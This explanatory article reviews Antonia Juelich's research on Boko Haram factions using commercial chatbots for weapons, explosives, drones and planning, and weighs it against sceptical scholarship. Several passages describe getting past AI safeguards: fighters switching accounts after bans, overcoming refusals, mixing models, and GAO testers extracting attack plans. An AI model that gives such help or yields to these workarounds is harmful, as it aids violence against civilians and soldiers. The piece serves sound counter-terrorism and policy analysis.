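# Boko Haram's Use of AI: The December 2026 Lawfare Report and the Evidence Behind It

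## The Lawfare article, Boko Haram and the AI tools involved

On 2 December 2026 Lawfare, an American online publication on law and national security, published Antonia Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). Boko Haram is a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. Juelich mainly argues that its members have made commercial AI chatbots, the same ones that students and office workers use, part of both their fighting and their daily work. The subtitle, "They're just the start," is a forecast that others will follow.

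Juelich is the international security lead at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, a research programme at the University of Cambridge. She says in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade. Her article presents an argument rather than a new investigation. Its material on Boko Haram comes from interviews with former members in summer 2025 and early 2026, and she had already published it in July in a study for the Cambridge programme. Most of the news coverage since then retells the same study, so it adds no independent evidence.

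Islamic State (the jihadist organisation that once ruled parts of Iraq and Syria) began training Boko Haram fighters to use AI around 2023, former members say, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, a summary for security professionals. ChatGPT had reached the public only in November 2022. Juelich's study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, came out on 10 July 2026. On 18 November, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*, which describes covert tests in which GAO staff got workable attack plans from four leading chatbots. The Lawfare article followed two weeks later and opens with the GAO result.

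Most of the testimony concerns 2023 and 2024, and only one former member could describe AI use as late as 2025, according to the AFP story in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The GAO ran its tests in spring 2026. Juelich therefore pairs older testimony about real fighters with recent evidence of what auditors could do, and together these don't necessarily show what fighters can do now.

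### Boko Haram and its factions

The movement formed in the early 2000s around Mohammed Yusuf, a popular preacher in Maiduguri, the capital of Borno State in Nigeria's far northeast. Critics coined the name Boko Haram, usually translated from Hausa as "Western education is forbidden", to ridicule Yusuf's attacks on Western education. The political scientist Vincent Foucher explains this origin in *Boko Haram* (2024), a history and map of the movement for the UN's disarmament research institute. Yusuf gathered followers across northeast Nigeria and the borderlands of Chad, Niger and Cameroon, and in July 2009 he launched an uprising that came to centre on Maiduguri. The security forces crushed it, and the police executed Yusuf in custody.

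His successor, Abubakar Shekau, rebuilt the movement under the name Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). It first killed officials and clerics it considered hostile, then killed more and more indiscriminately. From 2013 Shekau ordered his followers into rural strongholds, especially the Sambisa Forest and the shores and islands of Lake Chad. From there they attacked towns across three Nigerian states.

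Islamic State became involved with Boko Haram in 2014, first through online contacts and then through a small team of advisers who stayed for several months. According to Foucher, they taught military tactics, computers and video editing. The AI training that former members describe would thus continue the technical training Islamic State was already giving there about a decade earlier. In March 2015 Shekau pledged allegiance to Islamic State, and the movement became its West Africa Province, or ISWAP.

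Shekau ignored guidance from his superiors, had the leader of the visiting trainers flogged, and executed his top military commander, who had been close to the trainers. In 2016 a group of dissidents, including two of Yusuf's sons, fled to Lake Chad and won over nearly all the commanders there. Islamic State took their side that August. The dissidents kept the name ISWAP, Shekau went back to calling his followers JAS, and there have been two main factions ever since.

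The factions run themselves very differently. ISWAP built a bureaucracy on Islamic State's model, with an internal security service, and told Muslim civilians that they could live safely in its territory if they paid taxes and kept away from the government. It also became the stronger military force, and several times overran large army units and took their weapons. Under Shekau, JAS commanders acted largely on their own and lived by plunder. In May 2021 ISWAP fighters cornered Shekau in the Sambisa Forest, where he blew himself up. ISWAP absorbed only some of his fighters. Thousands surrendered to the authorities, while others held out as JAS in the northern part of Lake Chad, in the Gwoza hills on the Cameroonian border and around the town of Bama. ISWAP, already established in the southern part of the lake, took over the Sambisa Forest and the border area of Banki.

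News reports use the names inconsistently. AFP describes JAS as the group "better known as Boko Haram", while Xinhua's *Military kills 48 ISWAP fighters after repelling attacks in NE Nigeria* (2026) treats ISWAP and Boko Haram as separate groups. Juelich, like Foucher, uses "Boko Haram" for the whole movement. She interviewed former members of both factions, so readers who assume the narrower meaning will wrongly think her study leaves out ISWAP.

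The war has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS, which draws on Juelich's study. *The Making of the Boko Haram Army*, by HumAngle, a Nigerian newsroom that covers the conflict, reports that over 35,000 people were killed between 2009 and 2020 and that more than 300,000 others died from the war's indirect effects.

The violence is continuing. ISWAP began a new offensive at the start of 2025 and has since carried out more than 200 attacks and killed at least 500 people, according to *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, an analysis from the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African think tank. The analysis also describes JAS, long the weaker side militarily, as growing bolder against army posts. In mid-October 2026, suspected Boko Haram fighters killed at least 10 soldiers at an army base in Borno, according to Reuters'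 *Islamist fighters kill 10 soldiers in attack on northeast Nigeria army base* (2026). Two weeks later, Xinhua reported that ISWAP had attacked two military positions in Borno and Yobe states, and that the army said it had repelled both attacks and killed at least 48 fighters. On 2 December, the day Juelich's article appeared, two attacks a few hours apart killed 11 people in Borno, nine of them in a commercial vehicle hit by a roadside bomb, according to allAfrica's *B/Haram Kills 11, Burns Houses As Troops Neutralise 22 Terrorists in Borno* (2026).

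*Military Links Failed ISWAP Attack in Borno to Foreign Terrorist Facilitators* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the Nigerian military said it had identified three foreigners behind the attack, including a Palestinian it believes is the faction's overall trainer. According to ISS, ISWAP released a video in December 2024 of a foreign trainer teaching fighters to use heavy weapons. These reports are decent support for what Juelich heard about outsiders coming to the camps to teach, but the evidence that they teach AI comes only from her interviews.

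### Chatbots, safeguards and jailbreaks

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which ICCT (2026), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, defines as a type of AI trained on vast datasets of text to perform tasks such as answering questions, translating and summarising. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can respond to the user's particular case. The user describes a practical problem, gets a step-by-step answer, reports what went wrong and asks again. Juelich told AFP that this was new for jihadists, who had long been able to consult the internet and experienced commanders.

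Former members named six of these tools: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The first five are American and DeepSeek is Chinese, so the calls for action reported in Vincent Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026) are directed at both governments.

All the companies behind these tools use safeguards, which are measures to stop an AI system from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They can also filter what users type and what the model produces, and ban accounts. The GAO's testers encountered refusals, the removal of information and account suspensions. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request that its safeguards should have blocked. The user does this through the same text box as everybody else, without breaking into the company's computers.

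Much of what a fighter might want to know can be learned without a jailbreak. One case in Juelich's study concerns getting motorcycles across defensive trenches, and as AFP points out, a question about jumping a motorcycle over a ditch isn't obviously sinister. Juelich complains that safeguards should have stopped questions about explosives but did not. Because her study contains both sorts of request, the fact that Boko Haram got useful answers does not by itself prove that safeguards failed.

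It also matters where the model runs. A hosted chatbot runs on the company's machines, and users send it text over the internet. The company can look for misuse, tighten its safeguards for all users at once and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware (the largest models need a lot of it) and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing requests. The developer then can't see what those users ask or cut off their access.

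Some companies, such as DeepSeek, run a public chatbot and also publish weights, so a company's name in an interview doesn't show which one a fighter used. But according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described managing accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, and moving to another account when a company blocked one. This suggests they used hosted services. If the former members are right, most of this activity passed through computers that the AI companies control, where the companies had at least a chance of noticing it.

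### What researchers believed before the study

Until July 2026 most specialists thought that jihadist groups were adopting AI slowly, and mainly for propaganda. In June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described AI use by terrorist groups in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication". Its example from Nigeria was ISWAP's use of AI to edit videos and written messages. Three months later Carlotta Kozlowskyj listed propaganda, recruitment, social media and cyber operations as Islamic State's uses of AI in *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (2025). Some scholars had also objected to hype. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke criticized their field's habit of assuming that violent extremists adopt every new technology quickly and well.

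The view was never unanimous. MEMRI (2025), an American institute that monitors jihadist media, listed "operations" alongside propaganda and recruitment in the title of a November 2025 report, after three years of watching jihadists online.

Propaganda dominated the research largely because researchers could see it. They worked from the traces that groups and their supporters leave on forums and on the messaging service Telegram, and a commander who asks a chatbot how to service a captured weapon leaves no trace there. Juelich gave another reason in *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Lawfare podcast with Daniel Byman and Tricia Bacon. Online supporters had argued over whether AI was un-Islamic, and analysts took this as a sign that adoption was slow, although armed groups have good reason to hide what they do in private. Byman, who edits Lawfare's foreign policy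 coverage, added that many experts had become known for studying social media. Fieldwork might have corrected the picture, but Foucher observed in 2024 that fieldwork on Boko Haram remained rare, even though former members had been available for interviews for years.

So the older view rested on weak evidence about what happens inside the camps. Juelich's account may still be wrong, but it conflicts with earlier research less than it seems to, because she asked about something that earlier researchers mostly couldn't observe. Some colleagues have readily accepted her account. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) treats the study as having shown that terrorist groups already use chatbots to improve their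 operations.

Others doubt that AI changes very much. Two months before the study, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, that they had found only "limited evidence" that generative AI significantly enhances what terrorists can do. On the day the study came out, V.S. Subrahmanian wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) that AI would not transform terrorism overnight. Bacon, who studies terrorist organisations at American University, said on the podcast that the shift was largely incremental. The AI companies reply that their safeguards have improved since the period the former members describe.

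These people disagree about several different questions. One is whether 27 people who left an armed group remember accurately and tell the truth. Another is the size of the uplift, meaning what fighters could do with AI beyond what they could have done with the internet, their own experience and foreign trainers. Someone can believe every word of the interviews and still think the uplift was small, and Juelich's study does not measure it. A third question is whether safeguards hold today, which testimony about 2023 and 2024 can't answer. The subtitle's phrase "Just the start" is a claim about other groups and the future, including possible chemical or biological attacks, and interviews with former members of one movement can't establish it alone. Governments and AI companies also have to decide what to do, and a measure that makes sense against a trained network with paid accounts may do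 little about a lone plotter with a downloaded model.

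## The case that AI is now part of how Boko Haram works

Juelich claims that both factions set up units to work with chatbots and trained people to use them, which goes well beyond the occasional use of ChatGPT one would expect from some members of any armed group. "It's not just some individual commanders who became aware of AI," she told AFP in a story that eNCA carried. In the study, she writes that AI use "is institutionalized through specialized units and internal training", a line that ADF Magazine, a US military magazine about African security, quotes.

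She also says that Boko Haram adopted AI faster, more extensively and more systematically than analysts, herself included, had thought. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), she says this surprised her most.

The first training came roughly a year after ChatGPT's release, perhaps less. Long after that, outside experts were still describing much slower adoption. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Marcus Fowler, a former CIA agent who heads the cybersecurity firm Darktrace Federal, thought militant groups still saw the more sophisticated uses of AI as "aspirational". If Juelich's witnesses are right, ISWAP had by then been holding classes for about two years.

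The episode notes for *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (Juelich and Field, 2026), a podcast from the security publication War on the Rocks, include a stronger claim, that Boko Haram and other terrorist groups adopted AI faster than most governments did. That may be true, but interviews with former members of one movement can't show it. There is much better support for the narrower claim that Boko Haram's adoption of AI was well ahead of what analysts believed.

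### How the training reached the camps

Former ISWAP members say they learned to use AI from outsiders. According to HSToday, foreign operatives trained them repeatedly in person between 2023 and 2025. ASIS adds that Islamic State operatives also taught online, and that the training took place in several locations. The evidence for training in 2025 comes from a single former member.

One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. Chow recounts a former commander's memory of a workshop, possibly the same one, held in 2023 or 2024. Dozens of members crowded into a room with a big screen, where outsiders they called "the white guys" taught them to use the leading chatbots. The commander said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo.

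The logo is a small detail, but it supports Juelich's case. The man was senior enough for the trainers to invite, and he apparently met the technology in a lesson instead of bringing it in himself. By these accounts, ISWAP's leaders took up AI first, unlike in many offices, where staff began using chatbots on their own and managers wrote the rules afterwards.

The trainers also supplied laptops with privacy and encryption software, and members got accounts and paid subscriptions on several AI platforms, according to the Al Jazeera story in Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026). Support continued after the lessons ended and, according to ASIS, lasted several years in all. AFP likened this to the way big companies adopt technology. The comparison is fair, since senior members attended a launch session, and members received equipment and licences and could ask for help when things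 went wrong.

The trainers' identity is less certain. Al Jazeera reports that former members repeatedly named the wider Islamic State movement as the source of their training, while Chow writes that the trainers were "likely" part of its network. Trainees wouldn't necessarily know who had sent their trainers, but the attribution is plausible because Islamic State had sent advisers to the Boko Haram movement before.

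Former JAS members say they also received AI training, but through different jihadist contacts. JAS and ISWAP are enemies, so JAS can't simply have learned from the same programme. HSToday doesn't identify the contacts, which makes the evidence for JAS weaker than the evidence for ISWAP. Still, training in two rival factions with separate teachers would be harder to attribute to a single Islamic State project or to one Borno leader's interest in computers.

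The factions seem to have relied less on outsiders over time. The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that transnational jihadist networks provided the first training and that the Nigerian groups then built their own teams, which trained commanders. Contacts outside Nigeria still helped to manage accounts and subscriptions.

### Inside the AI units

By former members' accounts, the AI units sit behind the front line and have three jobs. They put questions to the chatbots, they turn the answers into advice for the chain of command, and they teach commanders. ASIS gives their size as between five and 20 people. One former JAS commander described a slightly larger one to Juelich, with 23 people working from a solar-powered room, where senior commanders would gather around a laptop to learn. (The mismatch between 20 and 23 is too small to mean much.)

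The factions staffed these units with engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers who, according to The New Humanitarian, were trusted people from senior operational and technical roles. Specialists are a practical choice because chatbots make mistakes, and someone who has spent years repairing guns is more likely to notice a wrong answer about a gun or know what to ask next. A specialist can also adapt general advice to the parts and people available in the camp.

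Boko Haram's AI unit also takes engineers' time away from other work, and a guerrilla force has few engineers. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that the leadership "places significant value" on AI. The leadership's willingness to commit scarce specialists and pay for subscriptions is stronger evidence of this than former members' statements.

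Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. Suppose a fighter comes back from a raid with a piece of equipment that nobody in the group recognises. Under the system that former members describe, the fighter asks a commander, who may be trained to use a chatbot or may pass the question to the AI unit. Whoever has the laptop describes the object to the chatbot and asks follow-up questions. The answer then goes back to the fighter.

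Leaders limited access to certain ranks to retain oversight, according to Small Wars Journal. They may also have been worried about security, since each extra user could expose an account or leave the camp with the knowledge. In practice, a member's trade seems to have mattered as much as rank. Al Jazeera reports that bomb-makers often kept laptops beside them while they worked and went back to the chatbot whenever they ran into a problem.

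Either faction could plausibly have set up a unit of this kind. According to ISS, both already had specialised services with their own internal units, including a religious police force, the *hisbah*, with a designated leader and agents who gather intelligence in civilian communities. Another specialised office would be expected of the bureaucratic ISWAP, but a room of 23 people with set duties doesn't fit well with JAS's looser command. Either JAS has become more orderly since Shekau's death in 2021, or it was never quite as loose as its reputation, or the former commander made the unit sound tidier than it was.

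The organisation is also why Juelich expects the practice to last. With people, devices, payments and access rules built around the chatbots, the capability no longer depends on what any single member knows. If only one commander in a faction were good with chatbots, the faction would lose the capability when that commander died or deserted. If a unit of 15 lost the same person, the other 14 would have similar training, the laptops and subscriptions would still work, and fighters would still know where to take their questions. The unit could train a replacement without waiting for a visitor from abroad.

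This argument matters because it connects the testimony to the present. Nearly everything the former members describe happened in 2023 and 2024, but Juelich told Chow that "this is very much a current national security problem", and the subtitle of Juelich's Lawfare article says that Boko Haram "has integrated" AI into its operations. If the use of AI is part of how the factions operate, it probably was still going on in December 2026 unless something had disrupted it, whereas there would be little reason to assume so if a handful of enthusiasts had been responsible for it.

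The access rules that give leaders control also make the capability vulnerable, because they concentrate the skill in a small number of people, rooms and accounts. A raid on one of those rooms, an AI company closing all of a unit's accounts at once, or the loss of the contacts abroad who help with payments would do more damage than in a movement where every fighter had a chatbot on a phone. Former members' testimony supports the claim that the capability can survive the loss of any one person, but it provides much less evidence about whether it can survive the loss of a whole unit. The witnesses have also all left the group, so they can't say how the units managed without them.

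### What the factions used it for

Boko Haram uses AI for a wider range of tasks than the headlines about bombs suggest. Al Jazeera's summary of the study describes chatbots as a routine source of technical and military advice before, during and after attacks.

Most of the detail concerns preparation for attacks. Former members said they used AI to plan, to identify military hardware they had seized, to find out why a weapon wasn't working, and to refine explosive devices. Some said they had used it to improve armed drones. The questions about captured equipment make sense because the movement has taken many of its weapons from the Nigerian army, without the manuals, instructors and spare parts that soldiers get with them. ASIS reports that operatives asked AI how to maintain and use specialised firearms they had stolen.

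After an attack, members went back to the chatbots to review what had gone wrong and look for improvements. Regular armies do this routinely. An armed group can do it without AI, and Boko Haram's commanders presumably always discussed their defeats. A chatbot adds advice that draws on a wide range of military writing and comes from a source with no stake in who gets the blame.

Former members say they got advice from AI on adjusting their tactics during operations. These accounts are the hardest to picture, because advice will not be much use in a 20-minute firefight if the question has to go from a fighter to a commander, then to a unit behind the lines, and the answer has to come back the same way. Advice could help in an operation that lasts many hours, or where a trained commander has a device to hand. Either way, somebody needs an internet connection. That is at least plausible in the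 bush, since The New Humanitarian lists Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, among the technologies that jihadist groups in West Africa are known to use.

The study also lists everyday uses such as logistics and operational security, which means keeping plans, movements and communications hidden from the enemy. *Boko Haram’s AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat*, a short news summary of the research, adds the translation of technical information. This may be one of the more useful items here, because much of the world's technical writing is in English, while many people in the region speak Hausa or Kanuri. One former member told Juelich that users could also speak their questions instead of typing them, which would help anyone who has trouble reading and writing.

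Juelich thinks this range of tasks is itself a finding. The members "really understood that it's a general-purpose technology", she told the Washington Examiner, and she calls AI an "operational assistant" that helps with whatever comes up. Boko Haram's members seem to have made a habit of consulting AI, rather than learning only one use for it from their trainers, such as getting instructions for one kind of weapon. One of them said they would ask the AI "anytime they did not have a clear understanding of something".

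Another gave a blunter reason: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." People who handle weapons and explosives have usually learned from each other and from accidents, so they would understandably welcome a source that seems to spare them the accidents, whether or not its answers are as accurate as they believe. Religion doesn't seem to have put them off either, despite the arguments among jihadists online. The title of Juelich's study, "God has helped us, and so will AI", is a quote from a former commander.

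Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that Juelich's report reinforced her own research. She said terrorist organisations use AI less for futuristic weapons programmes than for practical help with tasks such as surveillance and choosing targets. Her comments are useful support for the report, but she was partly restating Juelich's findings, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence from northeast Nigeria.

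One former ISWAP commander claimed that "there is nothing we haven't received an answer on". Others said that chatbots refused some requests, but that the factions treated refusals as obstacles trained users could often overcome.

Nobody outside the factions and the AI companies knows how heavily the factions relied on AI. Juelich's interviews show the kinds of question that members asked, but not how many questions a unit handled in a week, what share of attacks involved AI at any stage, or how often a commander read the advice and ignored it. The companies' account records could fill some of this gap if the companies could tell which accounts belonged to the units. Until then, it is safe to say that Boko Haram's use of AI was more extensive than analysts thought, since most of them thought it was limited to propaganda and little else, but the interviews don't show that AI is central to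 how the group fights.

### How the knowledge travels

Juelich thinks AI know-how is moving between armed groups along the same routes that have long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. Her interviews describe what arrived in northeast Nigeria, and from them she infers the network that sent it and the other places it may have gone.

Visitors came in person, taught selected commanders, left equipment behind and answered questions later, which is how one armed group normally teaches another to use a new weapon. Islamic State probably did not set up an entirely separate channel for chatbots.

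The study makes a larger inference when it argues that, because Islamic State runs its provinces "like an integrated global network", "similar training has likely reached other affiliates". The premise is reasonable, but Boko Haram's own history shows its limits. Shekau defied Islamic State's advisers, and other affiliates may likewise receive training and not use it. JAS also complicates the argument, because it found somebody to teach it even though it isn't an Islamic State province. That suggests the skill was spreading beyond one organisation's training programme, but the interviews don't establish through whom or how far.

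It is also harder to trace how a group learned to use chatbots than how it got drones or rifles. Someone has to smuggle in a drone, or at least its parts, and the new owner usually needs training to fly it. Anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot. *Voice of Khorasan*, an Islamic State media outlet, in 2025 published guidance on using AI, as Moustafa Ayad of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research group on extremism, confirmed in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). So another affiliate could have learned the same things without visits from trainers, or could have had the trainers and built nothing like the units in Borno. Finding out would require asking former members in Somalia or Afghanistan the questions that Juelich asked in Nigeria.

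## The case that AI changes terrorism only a little

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI and will use it more, but doubt that it lets them do much they couldn't do before. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University gave the fullest statement of this view in May 2026. CTC Sentinel's *From the Editors* introduces their article as examining whether generative AI (AI, such as chatbots, that produces text, images or other material) will transform what terrorists can do or whether the risks are "being overstated".

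### What a tool lets its user do

The article starts from affordance theory, which goes back to the psychologist James J. Gibson. An affordance is something that an object lets a particular user do, whether or not its designer intended it. A tree can give an animal food, refuge from predators or a view of the landscape. A squirrel can climb a tree that a cow can't, so the tree has different affordances for each.

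Terrorists often find uses for products that the designers never thought of. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA, which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, discovered that a cheap Swiss timer, sold to remind motorists when their parking meter would run out, was reliable enough to use in bombs. Glazzard and his co-authors conclude that terrorists are inventive with everyday things and rarely work "at the frontiers of knowledge". That seems right, but chatbots are now about as ordinary as parking timers were, so the example doesn't obviously support the view that AI changes terrorism only a little.

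A tool can also look more useful than it is, which theorists call a false affordance. Chatbots are an obvious example because their wrong answers can sound certain. On the Lawfare podcast by Byman and colleagues, Juelich said that former members had described people dying in experiments with explosives after following a chatbot's instructions. She couldn't tell whether the instructions were wrong or the people had followed them badly.

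The Coventry article judges how much generative AI offers terrorists by three tests, condensed from two older checklists of what makes a technology or an attack method attractive to them. The checklists have 19 items between them, and the article acknowledges that nobody has validated either one against data. Capability is what the technology can do and what its users believe it can do. Availability is how easily terrorists can get it and use it. Effect is what it achieves, physically and psychologically.

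On capability, the authors find many gains in efficiency. A chatbot can speed up propaganda production and gather information about a target faster than someone reading websites one by one. But terrorists have scouted targets for years using material already online, and they can use drones to see what that material doesn't show. The authors also find many scenarios for new methods of attack, but very little evidence that anyone has used a chatbot's answer to develop a method nobody had thought of before.

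Generative AI easily passes the availability test because it is cheap or free and simple to use. The authors caution that internet access is still patchy in some of the countries with the worst terrorism. In Chad, only 13 percent of people were online in 2025. This caution applies only weakly to Boko Haram, which operates in Chad's borderlands among other places, because a national average matters little to a group in which a few trained people share one connection and pass the answers on.

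They are most doubtful about AI's effect, which they discuss mainly in terms of propaganda. More posts don't necessarily bring more recruits, because people filter what they read through what they already believe, and because everyone else can now produce more posts too. Jihadists also value traditional religious authority, so their supporters may not take an AI-written sermon seriously. These arguments are persuasive about propaganda, but they have little bearing on a commander who wants to know why a captured gun keeps jamming, because that answer can be useful without persuading anyone.

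### Why armed groups stay with guns and bombs

The argument from efficiency doesn't explain why terrorists wouldn't use AI to try something more ambitious. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers an explanation. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote it with Daniel Byman, who hosted Juelich on the podcast.

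They describe most terrorist groups as conservative organisations because new weapons are risky and the old methods work. When a new bomb fails, the group has wasted scarce materials and embarrassed itself, and the testing may have exposed its members to the police. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of all terrorist attacks in the last decade.

Groups tend to adopt technology once it is on general sale and other people have shown that it works. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that even the September 11 attacks combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. They expect AI to follow the same pattern and its effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

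The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence for this case than it seems, because it counts the weapons attackers used and leaves out how they prepared. If a bomb-maker asks a chatbot for advice and then builds a bomb, the statistics record the attack as a bombing. Boko Haram's members say they asked mostly about guns, explosives and raids, so AI use could have spread through the whole movement without changing the figure.

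The point about costly failure also applies less to chatbots than to most new technology. Trying one costs almost nothing, and a group can discard a bad answer if someone recognises it as bad. The expense and danger come when someone acts on an answer. A cautious group might even like a tool that seems to let it run fewer experiments.

Broekaert and Clarke, in an essay for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, give a better reason to expect modest gains. They draw on research that separates explicit knowledge, which can be written in a manual, from tacit knowledge, which people get only by practising. Islamic State's car bombs in Iraq and Syria became more lethal through years of trial and error. Their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, largely because so many of the group's skilled engineers were dead. A chatbot could have supplied some of what those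 engineers had read, but probably much less of what they had learned by practice.

This limits what AI can do for a beginner more than what it can do for Boko Haram. Former members say the group's AI units already had people with that practice.

Broekaert and Clarke criticise both complacency and panic, so they are hard to class simply as sceptics. They think AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe, but likely attacks only moderately more severe. Much of what they found among Islamic State's supporters was amateurish. In June 2025 *Voice of Khorasan*, the magazine of the group's Afghan branch, declared AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then soon withdrew the declaration. One use the magazine suggested for AI was coming up with ideas for a modest fashion business.

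They nevertheless say that adoption starts with clumsy experiments, which are then refined, and may later rise sharply. On that view, silly early advice is poor evidence about what comes later. They also warn that small efficiencies can add up, as they did with the internet, which extremists first used for static websites and now depend on for much of their recruitment.

### The price of worrying about the wrong thing

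If AI changes terrorism only a little, a lot of alarm about it could do harm. Glazzard and his co-authors argue that governments have limited money and even less attention, so the time officials spend on AI-enabled terrorism is time taken from other counterterrorism work. They would also prioritize hostile states and criminal gangs that use AI for cyberattacks over terrorists.

They also worry about what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade: the more often people hear a danger mentioned, the more plausible it seems to them, and the more they mention it themselves. Their main example is the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, which was a large part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. A later example is cyberterrorism. Barack Obama warned of it in 2009, but nobody can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a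 terrorist organisation, and in those same years terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles.

These examples are fair, but Broekaert and Clarke chose them. They also quote a counterexample from Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, another terrorism analyst, who admitted that he and many colleagues had dismissed early warnings about drones because they imagined terrorists trying and failing to match American military drones. Islamic State adapted small drones instead. Analysts who doubted every new technology would have been right about cyberterrorism but wrong about drones.

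The budget argument is also only partly right. Analysts' hours and ministers' attention are limited, but AI companies do much of the work on chatbot safeguards at their own expense, so improving a filter at OpenAI doesn't use resources that would otherwise go to a checkpoint outside Maiduguri.

More importantly, the complaint is about hypothetical disasters. Glazzard and his co-authors ask their colleagues to restrain their imaginations and look at evidence. Interviews with people who say they used chatbots in a war are evidence, even if one doubts their reliability. The complaint applies more to Juelich's forecast about other groups than to her account of Boko Haram.

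### What the Cambridge study would overturn

None of these sceptics was answering Juelich, whose study came out after the Coventry article and on the same day as the CSIS brief. Broekaert and Clarke's observations of Islamic State's online supporters end in April 2026. The three works are also not wholly independent, because Byman and Subrahmanian support their view of the hype with a line taken word for word from the summary of the Coventry article.

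If the former members' accounts are accurate, they contradict the belief that jihadists were slow to take up AI. The Coventry article cites an unpublished 2026 paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a specialist on jihadism, who observed that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI at all and attributed this to a lack of operational need. According to the former members, ISWAP's first lessons took place about three years earlier, and the needs were operational from the start. The article's own suggestion that chatbots may be of limited use for operational problems would also look wrong, at least to the members who faced those problems.

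The accounts also conflict with the idea that propaganda is the main use of AI, and with part of Broekaert and Clarke's description of how Islamic State innovates. They think supporters and fighters experiment first and the organisation approves afterwards. But ISWAP's leaders apparently brought in trainers to teach selected commanders while supporters online were still arguing about whether an AI-generated newsreader was sinful.

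Broekaert and Clarke could easily have missed this. They looked for operational uses in the open channels on Islamic State's main chat server, in English, French, Arabic, Pashto and Urdu. They did not study private chats or messages in Hausa or Kanuri. They wrote that the small number of known plots involving AI reflects how little researchers can see.

The CSIS brief matches Juelich's findings from Nigeria better. Byman and Subrahmanian expected AI to help with scouting, translation, secure communications and the design of explosives, which is close to the list of uses Juelich reported. Their one clear error was to expect that terrorist groups, having few engineers, would struggle to make full use of advanced tools. Even that was partly right, since Juelich said on the podcast that Boko Haram's members themselves saw their shortage of technical expertise as the main limit on what they could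 get from AI.

Her study doesn't refute the central sceptical claim. Former members describe better-planned raids and improved versions of weapons that the movement already had or was trying to build, but no kind of attack that the world hadn't seen before. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, written with knowledge of the study, concludes that AI is making existing violence more efficient, and that governments should therefore concentrate on how the technology spreads instead of looking for entirely new threats.

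### When does efficiency become a new capability?

On the podcast, Byman asked both guests whether AI was making terrorists perhaps 20 percent better at what they already did or was a turning point like dynamite. Bacon chose the first, suggesting improvements of 5 or 10 percent in some areas for some groups, and maybe 20 percent at the high end. These figures are an expert's impression, and nobody has measured them. Bacon also said a larger change was possible among groups that have yet to form, since they could build their methods around AI from the start instead of adding it to existing ones.

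Juelich agreed that most of the gains so far were in efficiency, but she thought analysts set the bar for concern "way too high" when they insisted that a new capability be new to the world and not just to the group. Former ISWAP members told her that AI had been crucial in getting armed drones to work, after long experiments, internet searches and foreign help. Armed drones, though already common in wars elsewhere, were new to ISWAP.

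Her argument is stronger, and the sceptics' own reasoning supports it. Byman and Subrahmanian write that one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorists is letting less-trained people do what used to require an expert. That saves time for a group that already has an expert, but it may determine whether a group without one can do the work at all. Nor does it help soldiers attacked by an armed drone that other armies faced such drones years earlier.

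But a lower threshold for concern doesn't make the change large. The drone account also depends on the former members correctly identifying which of several kinds of help was decisive.

Byman's statements since July show how much of both positions one person can hold. On the day the CSIS brief came out, in a New York Times story excerpted on the link blog skybrian-links, Byman said that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" AI systems to get around safeguards. By September Byman was calling Juelich's research groundbreaking. The editor's note that Byman wrote for the December article by Juelich describes Boko Haram as having used AI to make itself "more deadly". (CTC Sentinel has moved as well. Its July issue, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a summary for water utilities, led with an article by Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, who counts more than 30 real plots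 or attacks in which AI gave operational help.)

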